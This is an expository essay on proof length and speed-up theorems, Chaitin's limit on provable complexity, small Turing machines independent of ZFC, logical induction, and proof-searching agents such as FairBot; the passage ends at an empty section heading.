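Induction may not be used for F. The axioms contradict each other, because applying the second one θ times gives F(θ), but Parikh proved that short proofs can't reach the contradiction if θ is large enough. θ has to be larger than the length of the proof by a tower of exponentials. A googol would be much too small, because lemmas like those that shorten proofs in the sequent calculus make it possible to prove F(n) in about (log n)² symbols, which is roughly 110,000 for a googol, again ignoring a constant factor.

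### Counting steps

When length means steps, some choices of axioms make Gödel's theorem false. Buss describes one, based on a method of William Craig's. For every theorem A of PA, let k be the code number of a PA proof of A, and take as an axiom

A and (SS…S0 = SS…S0), with k successor signs on each side

A program can recognise these axioms by counting the signs, decoding the proof and checking it. The axioms prove exactly the theorems of PA, and every theorem, including G, follows in the same small number of steps. The proofs are no shorter in symbols, because each axiom encodes the old proof in its huge number of signs.

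Parikh avoided such cases by considering only *schematic* systems, which have a finite number of patterns for rules and axioms, such as modus ponens and induction. For a schematic version of PA in which addition and multiplication are relations, he proved that if there is a fixed k such that A(n) has a proof of at most k steps for every number n, then PA proves "for all x, A(x)".

The proof uses the fact that there are only finitely many ways to arrange k applications of the rules. Every term in this language is 0 or a variable, preceded by some number of successor signs. Whether an arrangement can prove A(n) therefore depends on whether some equations about the numbers of signs have a solution. These equations involve only addition, so Presburger arithmetic can decide whether they have one. If the arrangements cover every n, PA can prove that they do. The formulas in these proofs have limited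 complexity, and PA can prove that such proofs have true conclusions.

Gödel's theorem for second-order arithmetic over PA follows from Parikh's theorem. Second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA), so it proves each sentence Con_PA(n) within a fixed number of steps. If PA could also do this, then by Parikh's theorem it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. So no function, computable or not, bounds the number of steps in PA in terms of the number in second-order arithmetic. When length is counted in symbols, such a function does exist, because only finitely many sentences have proofs below a given length.

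Kreisel conjectured that Parikh's theorem also holds for PA in its usual language, with function symbols for addition and multiplication. Terms can then branch, as in (x + y) · (z + x), and Parikh's equations no longer describe them. Cavagnetto's *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture* describes the conjecture as open, and Pudlák notes that it seems quite sensitive to how PA is formalised. Buss's 1994 proof of Gödel's theorem therefore replaces the consistency sentences with sentences directly asserting that they have no proof with few steps.

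In 2021, Buss listed as an open problem how many steps a theory needs to prove that none of its own proofs of at most n steps leads to a contradiction. No lower bound like n^ε was known at the time. Buss added that a lower bound can fail for some versions of PA, such as one whose axioms include every true equation giving the sum or product of two particular numbers. These equations are already theorems of PA, so adding them as axioms does not let it prove anything new.

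These axioms let PA prove Con_PA(n), the statement that no proof of a contradiction in PA has n or fewer symbols, in the same number of steps for every n. By a theorem about polynomial equations that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, Con_PA(n) is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation, with n as one of its coefficients, has a solution in natural numbers. PA can prove this equivalence once for all n. To prove Con_PA(n) for a particular n, we can then write down a solution and check it. However large the numbers are, the check uses the same number of additions and multiplications, and each takes one axiom. PA still cannot prove that Con_PA(n) holds for all n, so Kreisel's conjecture is false for this version of PA.

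A statement from ordinary combinatorics shows a much smaller speed-up. The Paris–Harrington theorem strengthens the finite Ramsey theorem, a result about colourings of finite sets. PA proves each case PH(k) but not the general theorem. Krajíček proved that the number of steps PA needs for PH(k) grows in proportion to k. Jeff Paris had shown that a proof of PH(k) must contain formulas of depth greater than k, and a proof with few steps never needs formulas much deeper than its conclusion, so the number of steps must grow with k. Second-order arithmetic proves the general theorem, so it proves every case in a constant number of steps.

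### Trees and a curious inference

Friedman's best-known examples concern finite trees. One is about lists in which the i-th tree has at most i vertices, each labelled with a number from 1 to 6. It states that, for some number n, every such list of n trees contains a tree that embeds in a later one in a way that preserves its labels and the points where its branches meet.

This follows fairly easily from a version of Joseph Kruskal's theorem, which says that every infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that embeds in a later one. The proof of that theorem uses principles about infinite sets. One can also prove the statement by purely finite means, choosing a large enough n and checking every list. *a very exciting claim 1*, a 2006 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, attributes to a 1985 paper by R. L. Smith the result that any proof of the statement in Π¹₂-TI₀,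 a theory far stronger than PA, needs at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of a thousand 2s.

The reason is that a proof that some number exists also limits how large the smallest such number can be. *271:Clarification of Smith Article* works out this limit for a closely related theory. The smallest n for the tree statement exceeds the limit that any shorter proof could give. In the same discussion, Friedman obtains an even larger lower bound for proofs of a three-label version in a weaker theory. The number of symbols in such a proof exceeds the running time of every Turing machine that the stronger theory can prove halts, using a proof whose number of symbols is at most a tower of a thousand 2s.

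George Boolos published a simpler example in 1987. It has five premises:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- D(1)
- if D(x), then D(x + 1)

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)). The first three premises imply that f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2^y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y 2s. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is much larger. In principle, we can start from D(1) and apply the last premise repeatedly until we reach D(f(5, 5)). Ketland gives Boolos's lower bound on the length of a first-order derivation as a tower of exponentials with 65,536 levels.

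A second-order derivation takes a page or two, and *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2022) confirmed this with a computer-checked version. Let N be the collection of all objects that belong to every set that contains 1 and is closed under adding 1. Two nested inductions show that if x and y are in N, so is f(x, y). The number 5 is in N, so f(5, 5) is too. The objects that satisfy D form a set that contains 1 and is closed under adding 1, so f(5, 5) satisfies D. *Some more curious inferences* identifies *comprehension* as the axiom scheme that makes this possible. Comprehension provides a set for every property the language can express.

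Boolos's example, usually presented as an illustration of Gödel's speed-up, involves no increase in power for first-order sentences. First-order logic can derive every first-order conclusion that the second-order system derives from the same first-order premises, so a computable function limits how much longer the first-order proof can be. Most of the reduction in length comes from finding the right definitions. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) automated the short proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, after people had worked out one or two suitable definitions for it to use.

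## The limit on provable complexity and what sets it

Moving to a stronger theory can shorten proofs that a weaker theory already has, but some facts about program length have no proof of any length in a given theory. Chaitin showed this in the mid-1970s. Call a theory *sound* if it proves only true sentences. For every sound theory T and universal machine U, there is a number L such that

T ⊬ K_U(x) > L, for every string x

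Nearly all of these unprovable statements are true, because there are so few short programs. PA can carry out this counting argument, so even when L is PA's own limit, it can prove that almost all strings of L + 11 bits have complexity above L, though it can't prove this of any particular string.

The proof uses a program like the one that showed K_U to be uncomputable. The program goes through all the proofs in T, from the shortest upwards, until one ends with "K_U(x) > L" for some x. It then prints that x and stops. Suppose the search, including T's axioms and rules, takes 5,000 bits, and the number L takes about 2 log₂ L more. With L = 5,100, the program is about 5,025 bits long. If it printed a string x, the complexity of x would be at most about 5,025. But T would have proved that the complexity of x is more than 5,100, and T proves only true sentences. So the search never ends, and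 T has no such proof.

Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998) quotes Chaitin's comparison with Berry's paradox, which concerns "the first natural number which cannot be named in less than a billion words". That phrase seems to name the number in far fewer words.

The theorem requires the theory to be consistent, but not necessarily sound. If some program of at most L bits prints x, a little arithmetic is enough to prove this by tracing the program's run, so a theory that contains this arithmetic and also proves K_U(x) > L is inconsistent. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states the theorem for consistent theories that contain Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction. An algorithm can compute a suitable L from any such theory, but no algorithm can then produce, for every such theory, a string whose complexity exceeds that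 L.

### Chaitin's reading

Most of the searching program consists of a fixed part and a description of T. Let H(T) be the length in bits of the shortest program that lists all of T's theorems. Chaitin's essay *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics* describes H(T) as the size of the most concise axioms for T. With some care over how the program stores L, the theorem holds for

L = H(T) + c

where c depends on U but not on T. Chaitin (1982), in *Godel's Theorem and Information*, took this to mean that axioms cannot yield a theorem that contains more information than they do, and compared it to deriving a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. On this reading, L measures the strength of T.

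Chaitin proved a similar limit for the *halting probability* Ω, the chance that U halts when coin tosses supply its program. T can determine at most H(T) + c′ bits of Ω. In *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer*, he gave the constant as 7,581 for his own universal machine and said it would differ for another.

### What the constant measures

If some L works for T and U, so does every larger number. Critics of Chaitin's reading therefore look at the smallest such L, the *characteristic constant* of T. The name comes from van Lambalgen's *Algorithmic information theory* (1989), an early critical discussion of Chaitin's claims. According to Raatikainen, van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between PA and ZF share one characteristic constant. Nobody knew whether ZF's constant was larger than PA's.

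Axioms can also be complicated without being strong. We can add to PA a new predicate R and axioms that state whether R holds of each number below a million, as decided by a million coin tosses. Any program that lists the theorems of this theory must contain about a million bits, so H(T) is now at least that large. But R is only an abbreviation for a property that PA could already define, so the theory proves nothing new about program lengths, and its characteristic constant is the same as PA's. Raatikainen uses definitions in this way to show that the constant does not follow the complexity of the axioms.

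T proves K_U(x) > n exactly when it can prove, of every program with at most n bits, that the program does not print x. Programs that halt cause no difficulty, because T can prove what they print by tracing each step. The obstacles are programs that never halt but that T cannot prove never halt. The constant is at least the length of the shortest such program, and that length need not reflect anything else about T. Raatikainen equates the constant with this length, which is slightly too simple, because T may be able to prove that a program doesn't print x without being able to prove that it never halts. For example, a program that looks for a contradiction in T, and prints 1 if it finds one, is no obstacle to proving that some other string is complex.

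A weak theory can therefore easily have a high limit. Let L be ZFC's characteristic constant on U. For each program of at most L + 1 bits that never halts, we add to Robinson arithmetic the axiom that it never halts. This adds only finitely many axioms. The new theory proves K_U(x) > L + 1 whenever this is true, so its constant is higher than ZFC's, yet it can prove hardly any ordinary mathematics. Raatikainen gives a similar example with second-order arithmetic in place of ZFC.

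Chaitin's proof gives a valid limit, and Raatikainen thinks the "fatal mistake" was to treat it as the smallest one. No algorithm can find the smallest limit in general. If one could, we could use it to find a program that never halts but that T cannot prove never halts, add the fact that it never halts to T as an axiom, and repeat. This would eventually list every program that never halts, which would solve the halting problem.

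### A machine with a limit of one bit

Raatikainen also shows that, for any theory, some numbering of Turing machines reduces the constant to zero. The same idea works for program length. Take an ordinary machine U and a sound theory T, say ZFC, and define a machine V:

- if the program is the single bit 0, search the proofs of T for one that ends with "K_V(x) > 1" for some x, and print that x;
- if the program is 1 followed by y, do whatever U does with y.

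The definition of V refers to V itself, which Stephen Kleene's fixed-point theorem allows, much as Gödel's diagonal construction lets a sentence refer to itself. If the search succeeded, a one-bit program would print x, although T had proved that x needs more than one bit. T is sound, so the search never succeeds. T therefore cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than 1 on V, and neither can any weaker theory. PA and ZFC have the same constant on this machine.

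V hardly differs from U as a measure of complexity. The program 0 never prints anything, so K_V(x) = K_U(x) + 1 for every x. Now let V′ be a machine that obviously runs forever on the program 0 and otherwise works like V. V and V′ have the same output on every program, so they assign the same complexity to every string. But T can prove that V′ prints nothing on 0, so its limit on V′ is one bit higher than its limit on U, and the limit on U may be thousands of bits. The constant can thus depend on how a machine's definition is worded, even when the wording doesn't affect complexity. The invariance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns complexities and not what a theory can prove about them.

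Solovay found a comparable machine for Ω. If ZFC is sound about arithmetic, it cannot determine any bit of that machine's halting probability. Calude (2002) extended the construction in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, showing that every halting probability of a universal machine is also the halting probability of some universal machine for which ZFC can determine only the 1s before the first 0.

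The constant c can also be much larger than the complexity of the axioms. Suppose a third machine lists the theorems of T when its program is 0, runs U on y when its program is 1 followed by a million zeros and then y, and runs forever otherwise. H(T) is one bit on this machine, but T can prove that every string has complexity above a million. Chaitin's theorem still holds, because c is at least a million here. Raatikainen grants that such codings are "quite bizarre" but denies that any one coding is privileged.

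### What remains of the reading

Chaitin's result still limits what a given number of bits of axioms can achieve, and well-chosen axioms come close to that limit. Let N be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt on U, and add to PA the true axiom that exactly N of them halt. Writing N takes at most n + 1 bits. In the new theory, one can prove that a string has complexity above n by running all these programs until N of them have halted, concluding that the others never will, and checking that none of the N printed the string. So an axiom of a little over n bits raises the limit on provable complexity to at least n, whereas a million bits used on the predicate R do not raise it.

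One can also get such axioms by tossing a coin. If x is the result of L + 31 tosses, the axiom K_U(x) > L has less than a one in a billion chance of being false. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) shows that adding random axioms of this kind does not help to prove interesting new theorems. Even a theory with true axioms of this form for most strings of every length can remain weak. But adding all the true axioms of this form makes it possible to prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts.

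The broader claim about weights is false if weight means Kolmogorov complexity. If s is a number with a million random digits, the theorem s = s takes millions of bits to write, but it follows from the short axiom that everything equals itself. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) reports that the principle also fails if weight means a sentence's complexity minus its length. Some other weightings satisfy it, including the trivial one that gives every theory the same weight. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) looked for a new way to vindicate Chaitin, but ended with a statement he called "significantly weaker" than the full principle.

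### The smallest machine that ZFC cannot settle

The obstacles are programs that never halt although T cannot prove it, which raises the question of how small such a program can be. For ZFC, researchers usually measure size by counting the states of a Turing machine with one tape and two symbols that starts on a blank tape. The typical machine searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC and halts if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

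Such a machine also limits what ZFC can prove about the *Busy Beaver* number BB(n), the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting. If the machine has n states and ZFC could prove the value of BB(n), then ZFC could also prove that the machine is still running after BB(n) steps and so never halts, which would prove ZFC's own consistency.

Adam Yedidia's thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), gave the first explicit machine, with 340,943 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, reduced this to 7,910. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records, of which these are the main ones:

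| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

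The last three have computer-checked proofs. The current record is 215 states, about 1,600 times fewer than in 2015, although ZFC has not changed. Much of the reduction came from better compilers and from finding theories that are easier to encode. Instead of ZFC, a machine can search any theory that ZFC can prove to be consistent exactly when ZFC is. Wade's machine leaves out the axiom of regularity, which, among other things, forbids a set from being a member of itself. An October post by theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the theory behind the 230-state machine seems to have just one axiom scheme. The axiom of choice makes no difference to the smallest possible count, because if ZFC can prove that a machine never halts, so can ZF.

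Matthew House adapted Wade's 432-state machine to two other theories in February 2026. The version for PA has 372 states, and the version for ZFC with an additional axiom about very large infinite sets, a much stronger theory, has 493. With the design held roughly fixed, these huge differences in strength changed the count by about 60 states in each direction, while better encodings later reduced the count for ZFC alone by 217, to 215. PA cannot settle the 215-state machine either, so 215 replaces 372 as the better bound for PA.

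A November post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a report of a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, another set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations is weaker than ZFC, so this machine does not set a new record for ZFC.

The count depends just as heavily on the machine model. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that any Turing machine can be converted into one with two states if the new machine can use more symbols. His method would turn the 215-state machine into a two-state machine with fewer than 2,000 symbols. If the model had a built-in instruction to search ZFC for a contradiction, one state would probably be enough.

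In the usual two-symbol model, the smallest number of states n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) is between 6 and 215. It is at least 6 because the proof of the value of BB(5) uses only methods available in ZF. Aaronson conjectured in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10).

The record gives a rough estimate of Chaitin's limit for ZFC. About 4,200 bits are enough to specify a machine with 215 states, by the formula for the number of n-state machines. A machine that searches for a theorem about complexity would need a larger table than one that searches for a contradiction, but perhaps not much larger. If so, on a reference machine that reads such tables as programs, ZFC cannot prove that any particular file, however large and disordered, needs a program of more than a kilobyte or two.

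## Degrees of belief in unproved sentences

Most true statements about program length have no proof in a given theory, and many theorems have only proofs that are too long to write out. An agent that relied on proof alone would have no opinion about any of these sentences, but mathematicians often have good reasons to think a conjecture is probably true.

Ordinary probability theory does not describe degrees of belief in unproved sentences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. The laws of probability make B at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so someone who obeys them must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating the digit. An agent with limited computing power needs less demanding rules.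 The best-known proposals for such rules each start from a chosen grammar, list of sentences or list of betting strategies, and the choice affects what the agent believes.

### Random theories

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) defines the probability of a sentence as the chance that it joins a theory built at random. A grammar endlessly generates random sentences, with short ones more likely, and each sentence joins the theory unless it contradicts those already there. A provable sentence has probability 1, because it never contradicts a consistent theory and the grammar is bound to generate it eventually. A refutable sentence has probability 0. Demski starts with an empty theory, but one could start with the axioms of PA.

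The degree of belief in an undecided sentence depends on the grammar. Demski's grammar names its basic symbols by number and writes each number one digit at a time, where each of the ten digits and the option to stop has a 1/11 chance. A symbol numbered 7 is therefore 11 times as likely to be generated as one numbered 77, so renumbering the symbols changes the prior.

A tiny language shows the effect exactly. Its only basic sentence is p, for "the lamp is on", and its only other symbol is a negation sign. The grammar writes a negation sign with probability 1/4 and goes on, or writes p with probability 3/4 and stops. The lamp is on if the number of negation signs is even, which has probability

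3/4 × (1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + …) = 0.8

The first sentence determines whether the lamp is on, because later sentences are not allowed to contradict it. If the same grammar is used for a language whose basic sentence is q, meaning "the lamp is off", the probability that the lamp is on falls to 0.2. Both languages can state the same facts, and translating between them adds or removes one negation sign.

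A different grammar can just as easily produce larger changes. An undecided sentence's probability is at least its chance of being drawn first. A grammar that draws A 99% of the time therefore makes A at least 99% probable, and one that draws "not A" 99% of the time makes A at most 1% probable. Each theorem has the same probability under both grammars.

Nobody can run Demski's process exactly, because no algorithm can always tell whether a sentence contradicts a theory. Demski approximates it by building a series of random theories, searching each for contradictions longer than the last, and counting how many contain the sentence whose probability is being estimated. The estimates converge to the right probability with any exhaustive proof search. But until the search finds a contradiction, the procedure treats a refutable sentence like any other. Early estimates therefore depend on proof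 length, which varies with the deductive system, as well as on the grammar.

Demski, Benja Fallenstein and a colleague later replaced the grammar with a universal machine that prints sentences when it runs random programs, as *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains. The invariance theorem gives less protection here than for sequence prediction, because a change of machine can change the chance of each draw by a constant factor, and these factors can multiply over infinitely many draws. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that the modified prior also lacks the good properties that Solomonoff's method has on empirical problems.

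### Weights on models

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, put the weights on *models*, which are mathematical structures in which a given sentence is true. They list all sentences that have a suitable kind of model, choose one such model for each, and give the model chosen for the i-th sentence the weight 1/(i(i+1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

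Every sentence on the list has a positive probability, but how large it is depends on the order of the list and on the models. Suppose the first sentence is "everything equals itself". An undecided sentence A can be true or false in the model chosen for this first sentence, and that choice alone changes the probability of A by 1/2.

Someone who starts with one of these priors can learn general laws, whatever the list and the models. Suppose the ravens are numbered from 0. In a suitable model, roughly speaking, the language has a name for everything that could make a difference, so as n grows, the probability that ravens 0 to n are all black falls towards the probability that every raven is black. If these probabilities are 0.0101 and 0.01, someone who has seen that ravens 0 to n are black should be 99% sure that all ravens are black, and this figure approaches 100% as they see more black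 ravens. Someone whose prior treats each raven as a separate coin toss can never learn this, because that prior gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero.

A small addition to the language can remove this ability to learn. Hutter and colleagues leave out the *description operator*, which means "the one thing such that…". It adds no expressive power, since sentences that use it can be rewritten simply without it. But suppose a model has extra numbers besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the only raven that is not black has one of these extra numbers. Without the operator, no expression names this raven, so the model is unsuitable and gets no weight. With the operator, "the one raven that is not black" names it, and the model can get some weight. Ravens 0, 1, 2 and so on are all black in this model, so observing them never counts against it, even though "all ravens are black" is false there.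 Belief in the general law therefore need not approach certainty.

These priors are also uncomputable. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable procedure can even approximate a prior that learns general laws in this way, never rules out a sentence without a disproof, and meets a weak consistency condition. Demski's prior has a computable approximation, but Demski acknowledges that the probability it assigns to a general law need not approach 1 as confirmed instances accumulate.

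### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical induction* starts from a condition on how beliefs change over time. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A *deductive process* publishes a finite set of theorems that grows over time. On day n, for example, the set might contain all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n symbols.

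A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares whose trades for day n a program can compute in time polynomial in n. The value of its holdings depends on which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the prices if its net worth under these assignments never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

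Suppose a share in 1 + 1 = 2 always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader has risked at most 50 dollars and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so these prices do not form a logical inductor.

The amount a trader buys must vary continuously with the prices, because sentences can refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when it costs less than 50 cents. If a trader bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, no price would balance trade. With continuous strategies, a balancing price always exists, and for this sentence it is close to 50 cents.

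Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm lists all the traders and combines them into one firm, in which the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). On day n the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm's trades would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore stays below one dollar. No trader can exploit these prices, because the firm would then get a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains while its other traders could lose only their budgets, and its total gain would eventually exceed one dollar.

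### Guarantees in the limit and beliefs on a given day

The order in which the traders are listed strongly affects early prices. The k-th trader joins the firm only on day k, so the millionth trader has no influence on the first 999,999 days. The order of the theorems matters too, since a trader who has bought shares in a theorem may have to wait for it to appear.

Other properties hold for every logical inductor over a given consistent theory, whatever the order of the traders or theorems. The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences and a value strictly between 0 and 1 for undecided ones. An undecided sentence's price can't converge to 0 because a trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader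 would get an unlimited number of shares for that dollar. The sentence could still be true, so the trader's possible net worth would have no upper limit.

None of this constrains the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price to 0 on day 23. There is also no algorithm that takes a theorem and a margin and calculates a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, because the price of a non-theorem has a limit below 1 and so, for a small enough margin, would eventually fall outside it after the calculated day.

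For a sentence φ that the theory does not refute, Garrabrant and colleagues also prove an *Occam bound* on the limiting price P_∞(φ):

P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−K_U(φ))

where K_U(φ) is the prefix complexity of φ and C is a positive constant. If the theory does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) is at most 1 − C × 2^(−K_U(φ)). The bound holds with any universal machine U, because a change of machine only changes C. However, C also depends on the inductor, and the theorem gives no value for it. With C = 1, a 20-bit sentence would have a limiting price of at least about one in a million. With C = 2^(−1000), the bound would allow 2^(−1020). It therefore excludes certainty without a proof, but gives no usable figure for any single sentence. Similarly, the limiting prices give any finite string of data at least a constant times its probability under a universal prior.

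### Learning before the proofs appear

Logical inductors can learn patterns in theorems whose proofs are still out of reach. Suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that the theory can't prove this in general. For each n, let φ_n be the sentence that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. One can prove φ_n by running the program, and the deductive process might take until day 2^n to do so. But φ_n is easy to write down, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any efficiently computable sequence of theorems

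P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows

where P_n(φ_n) is the price of φ_n on day n. If the price were below 0.99 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. The trader would gain at least a cent each time and never risk more than a dollar.

This result does not depend on proof length, so it also covers the sentences that gave rise to Gödel's speed-up. Let φ_n be the sentence that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most 2^(2^n) symbols. PA's proofs of these sentences soon become far too long to write out, but for large enough n, a logical inductor over PA assigns φ_n a probability close to 1 by day n, even without Con(PA) as an axiom. The result holds for every deductive system for PA, because it holds for any process that lists PA's theorems.

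Some dependence on proof length remains. The trader cannot collect until the earlier sentences have been proved, and the theorem gives no day by which the prices will have improved. The theorem also concerns infinite sequences, so it implies nothing about a single hard conjecture.

Some sequences have no pattern that a trader can use. The Ackermann function grows so fast that the digits of π at the positions it gives are far too distant to calculate. If no efficient method predicts them, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10% until the digit is known. The price of a refutable sentence can also fall close to zero long before its disproof appears, which makes it hard to ask what would follow from the sentence. A variant called *Counterfactual Induction* uses proof length for such questions.

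The polynomial time limit on traders is another arbitrary choice, but it matters less than one might expect. A logical inductor built for that limit also provides one for a more generous limit if its prices are read less often. *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* takes the prices of an ordinary logical inductor on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the last. These prices, with the theorems published by those days, form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit.

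### How far limiting beliefs can differ

Two logical inductors over PA agree in the limit on every sentence that PA proves or refutes, but they can disagree about undecided sentences. The clearest results concern *universal inductors*, a variant whose prices form a probability distribution every day and are updated by conditioning on theorems. For any probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits, and any finite number of questions that each depend on finitely many bits, some universal inductor's limiting beliefs match the distribution's probabilities as closely as desired. This fails for some questions that depend on infinitely many bits.

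Universal priors come to agree in their predictions because each prior gives every string at least a constant times the probability that any other gives it. *Universal Inductors* leaves open whether the limits of any two universal inductors are related in the same way. If they aren't, the usual argument for eventual agreement does not apply to them.

Averaging doesn't remove the differences either. The average of two universal priors is another universal prior, but *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* constructs two logical inductors over PA whose average is not a logical inductor. The construction uses a sequence of sentences, each true exactly when the first inductor prices it below 50 cents. The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. The second inductor allows traders enough extra computing time to calculate the first inductor's prices, so its prices approach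 0 or 100 cents, whichever is correct. The averages are then close to 25 or 75 cents, and a trader can exploit them by selling at 25 and buying at 75, which is the right trade nearly every time.

This example concerns prices on particular days, so it doesn't show what happens to the limits. In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat points out that not every average of limiting beliefs can be the limiting beliefs of a logical inductor. There are uncountably many ways to weight an average of two, but only countably many logical inductors, since each is computable. Eisenstat doesn't settle whether the answer is different when the weights are rational or computable.

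## Agents that search for proofs up to a length limit

Some agents search for a proof or program within a fixed limit instead of using degrees of belief. If the search succeeds, they act on the result. Otherwise, they take a default action. Their behaviour therefore depends on which proofs or programs fit within the limit.

### Programs that read each other's source code

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are programs that read each other's source code before acting. A program can cooperate safely by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but it will defect against a copy with one extra space in its code.

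*FairBot* responds to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written. FairBot_k searches all proofs of at most k symbols in some formalism S. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. If S is sound, FairBot_k never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This result is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that, of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked about this case, around 95% expected both searches to fail. If the searches had no limit, cooperation would follow immediately from Löb's theorem, since PA can verify that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs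 cooperate. With a limit, the argument needs a version of the theorem that accounts for the number of symbols in a proof.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Critch (2016) proved such a version. Write □_n A for "A has a proof in S of at most n symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit that increases with k. The theorem is:

if S ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some k₂, S ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k)

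S must be able to describe every computable function and to write the number k in about log k symbols. It must also be able to check its own proofs, so that whenever a statement has a proof of n symbols in S, S also has a proof of at most e(n) symbols that this proof exists. The limit f(k) has to grow faster than e(a × log k), where a is a constant that depends on S.

For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is "both copies cooperate" and f(k) is k. The proof has five steps:

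1. Gödel's diagonal construction gives a sentence Ψ that S proves equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, then p(k)". The number g will be chosen in step 5.
2. Reasoning in S, suppose that Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols. Then S also has a proof, of at most e(g) symbols, that the first one exists. Together they give a proof of p(k) with about g + e(g) symbols.
3. If g + e(g) is less than k, both copies find this proof and cooperate, so p(k) is true.
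4. S has now proved "if Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, then p(k)", which is equivalent to Ψ. The argument is the same for every k except for the numerals, so this proof of Ψ has about a × log k symbols.
5. Let g be that length. Then Ψ does have a proof of at most g symbols, S can check it, and p(k) follows.

Both copies therefore cooperate once a × log k + e(a × log k) is below k. Suppose the proof of Ψ takes 1,000 × log₂ k symbols. Then k has to exceed about 193,000 if e(n) is 10n, and about 880 million if e(n) is n². If e(n) were 2^n, e(1,000 × log₂ k) would be k^1000, which is larger than k for every k above 1, so the theorem would not apply.

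Critch and his co-authors assume that e(n) is at most a constant times n. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a proof that e(n) is at most polynomial in n for one formalism, a sequent calculus for PA with two extra symbols for the actions. A polynomial bound is enough because k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. The Lean proof assistant has checked their results, including FairBot's cooperation with itself.

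### What the deductive system determines

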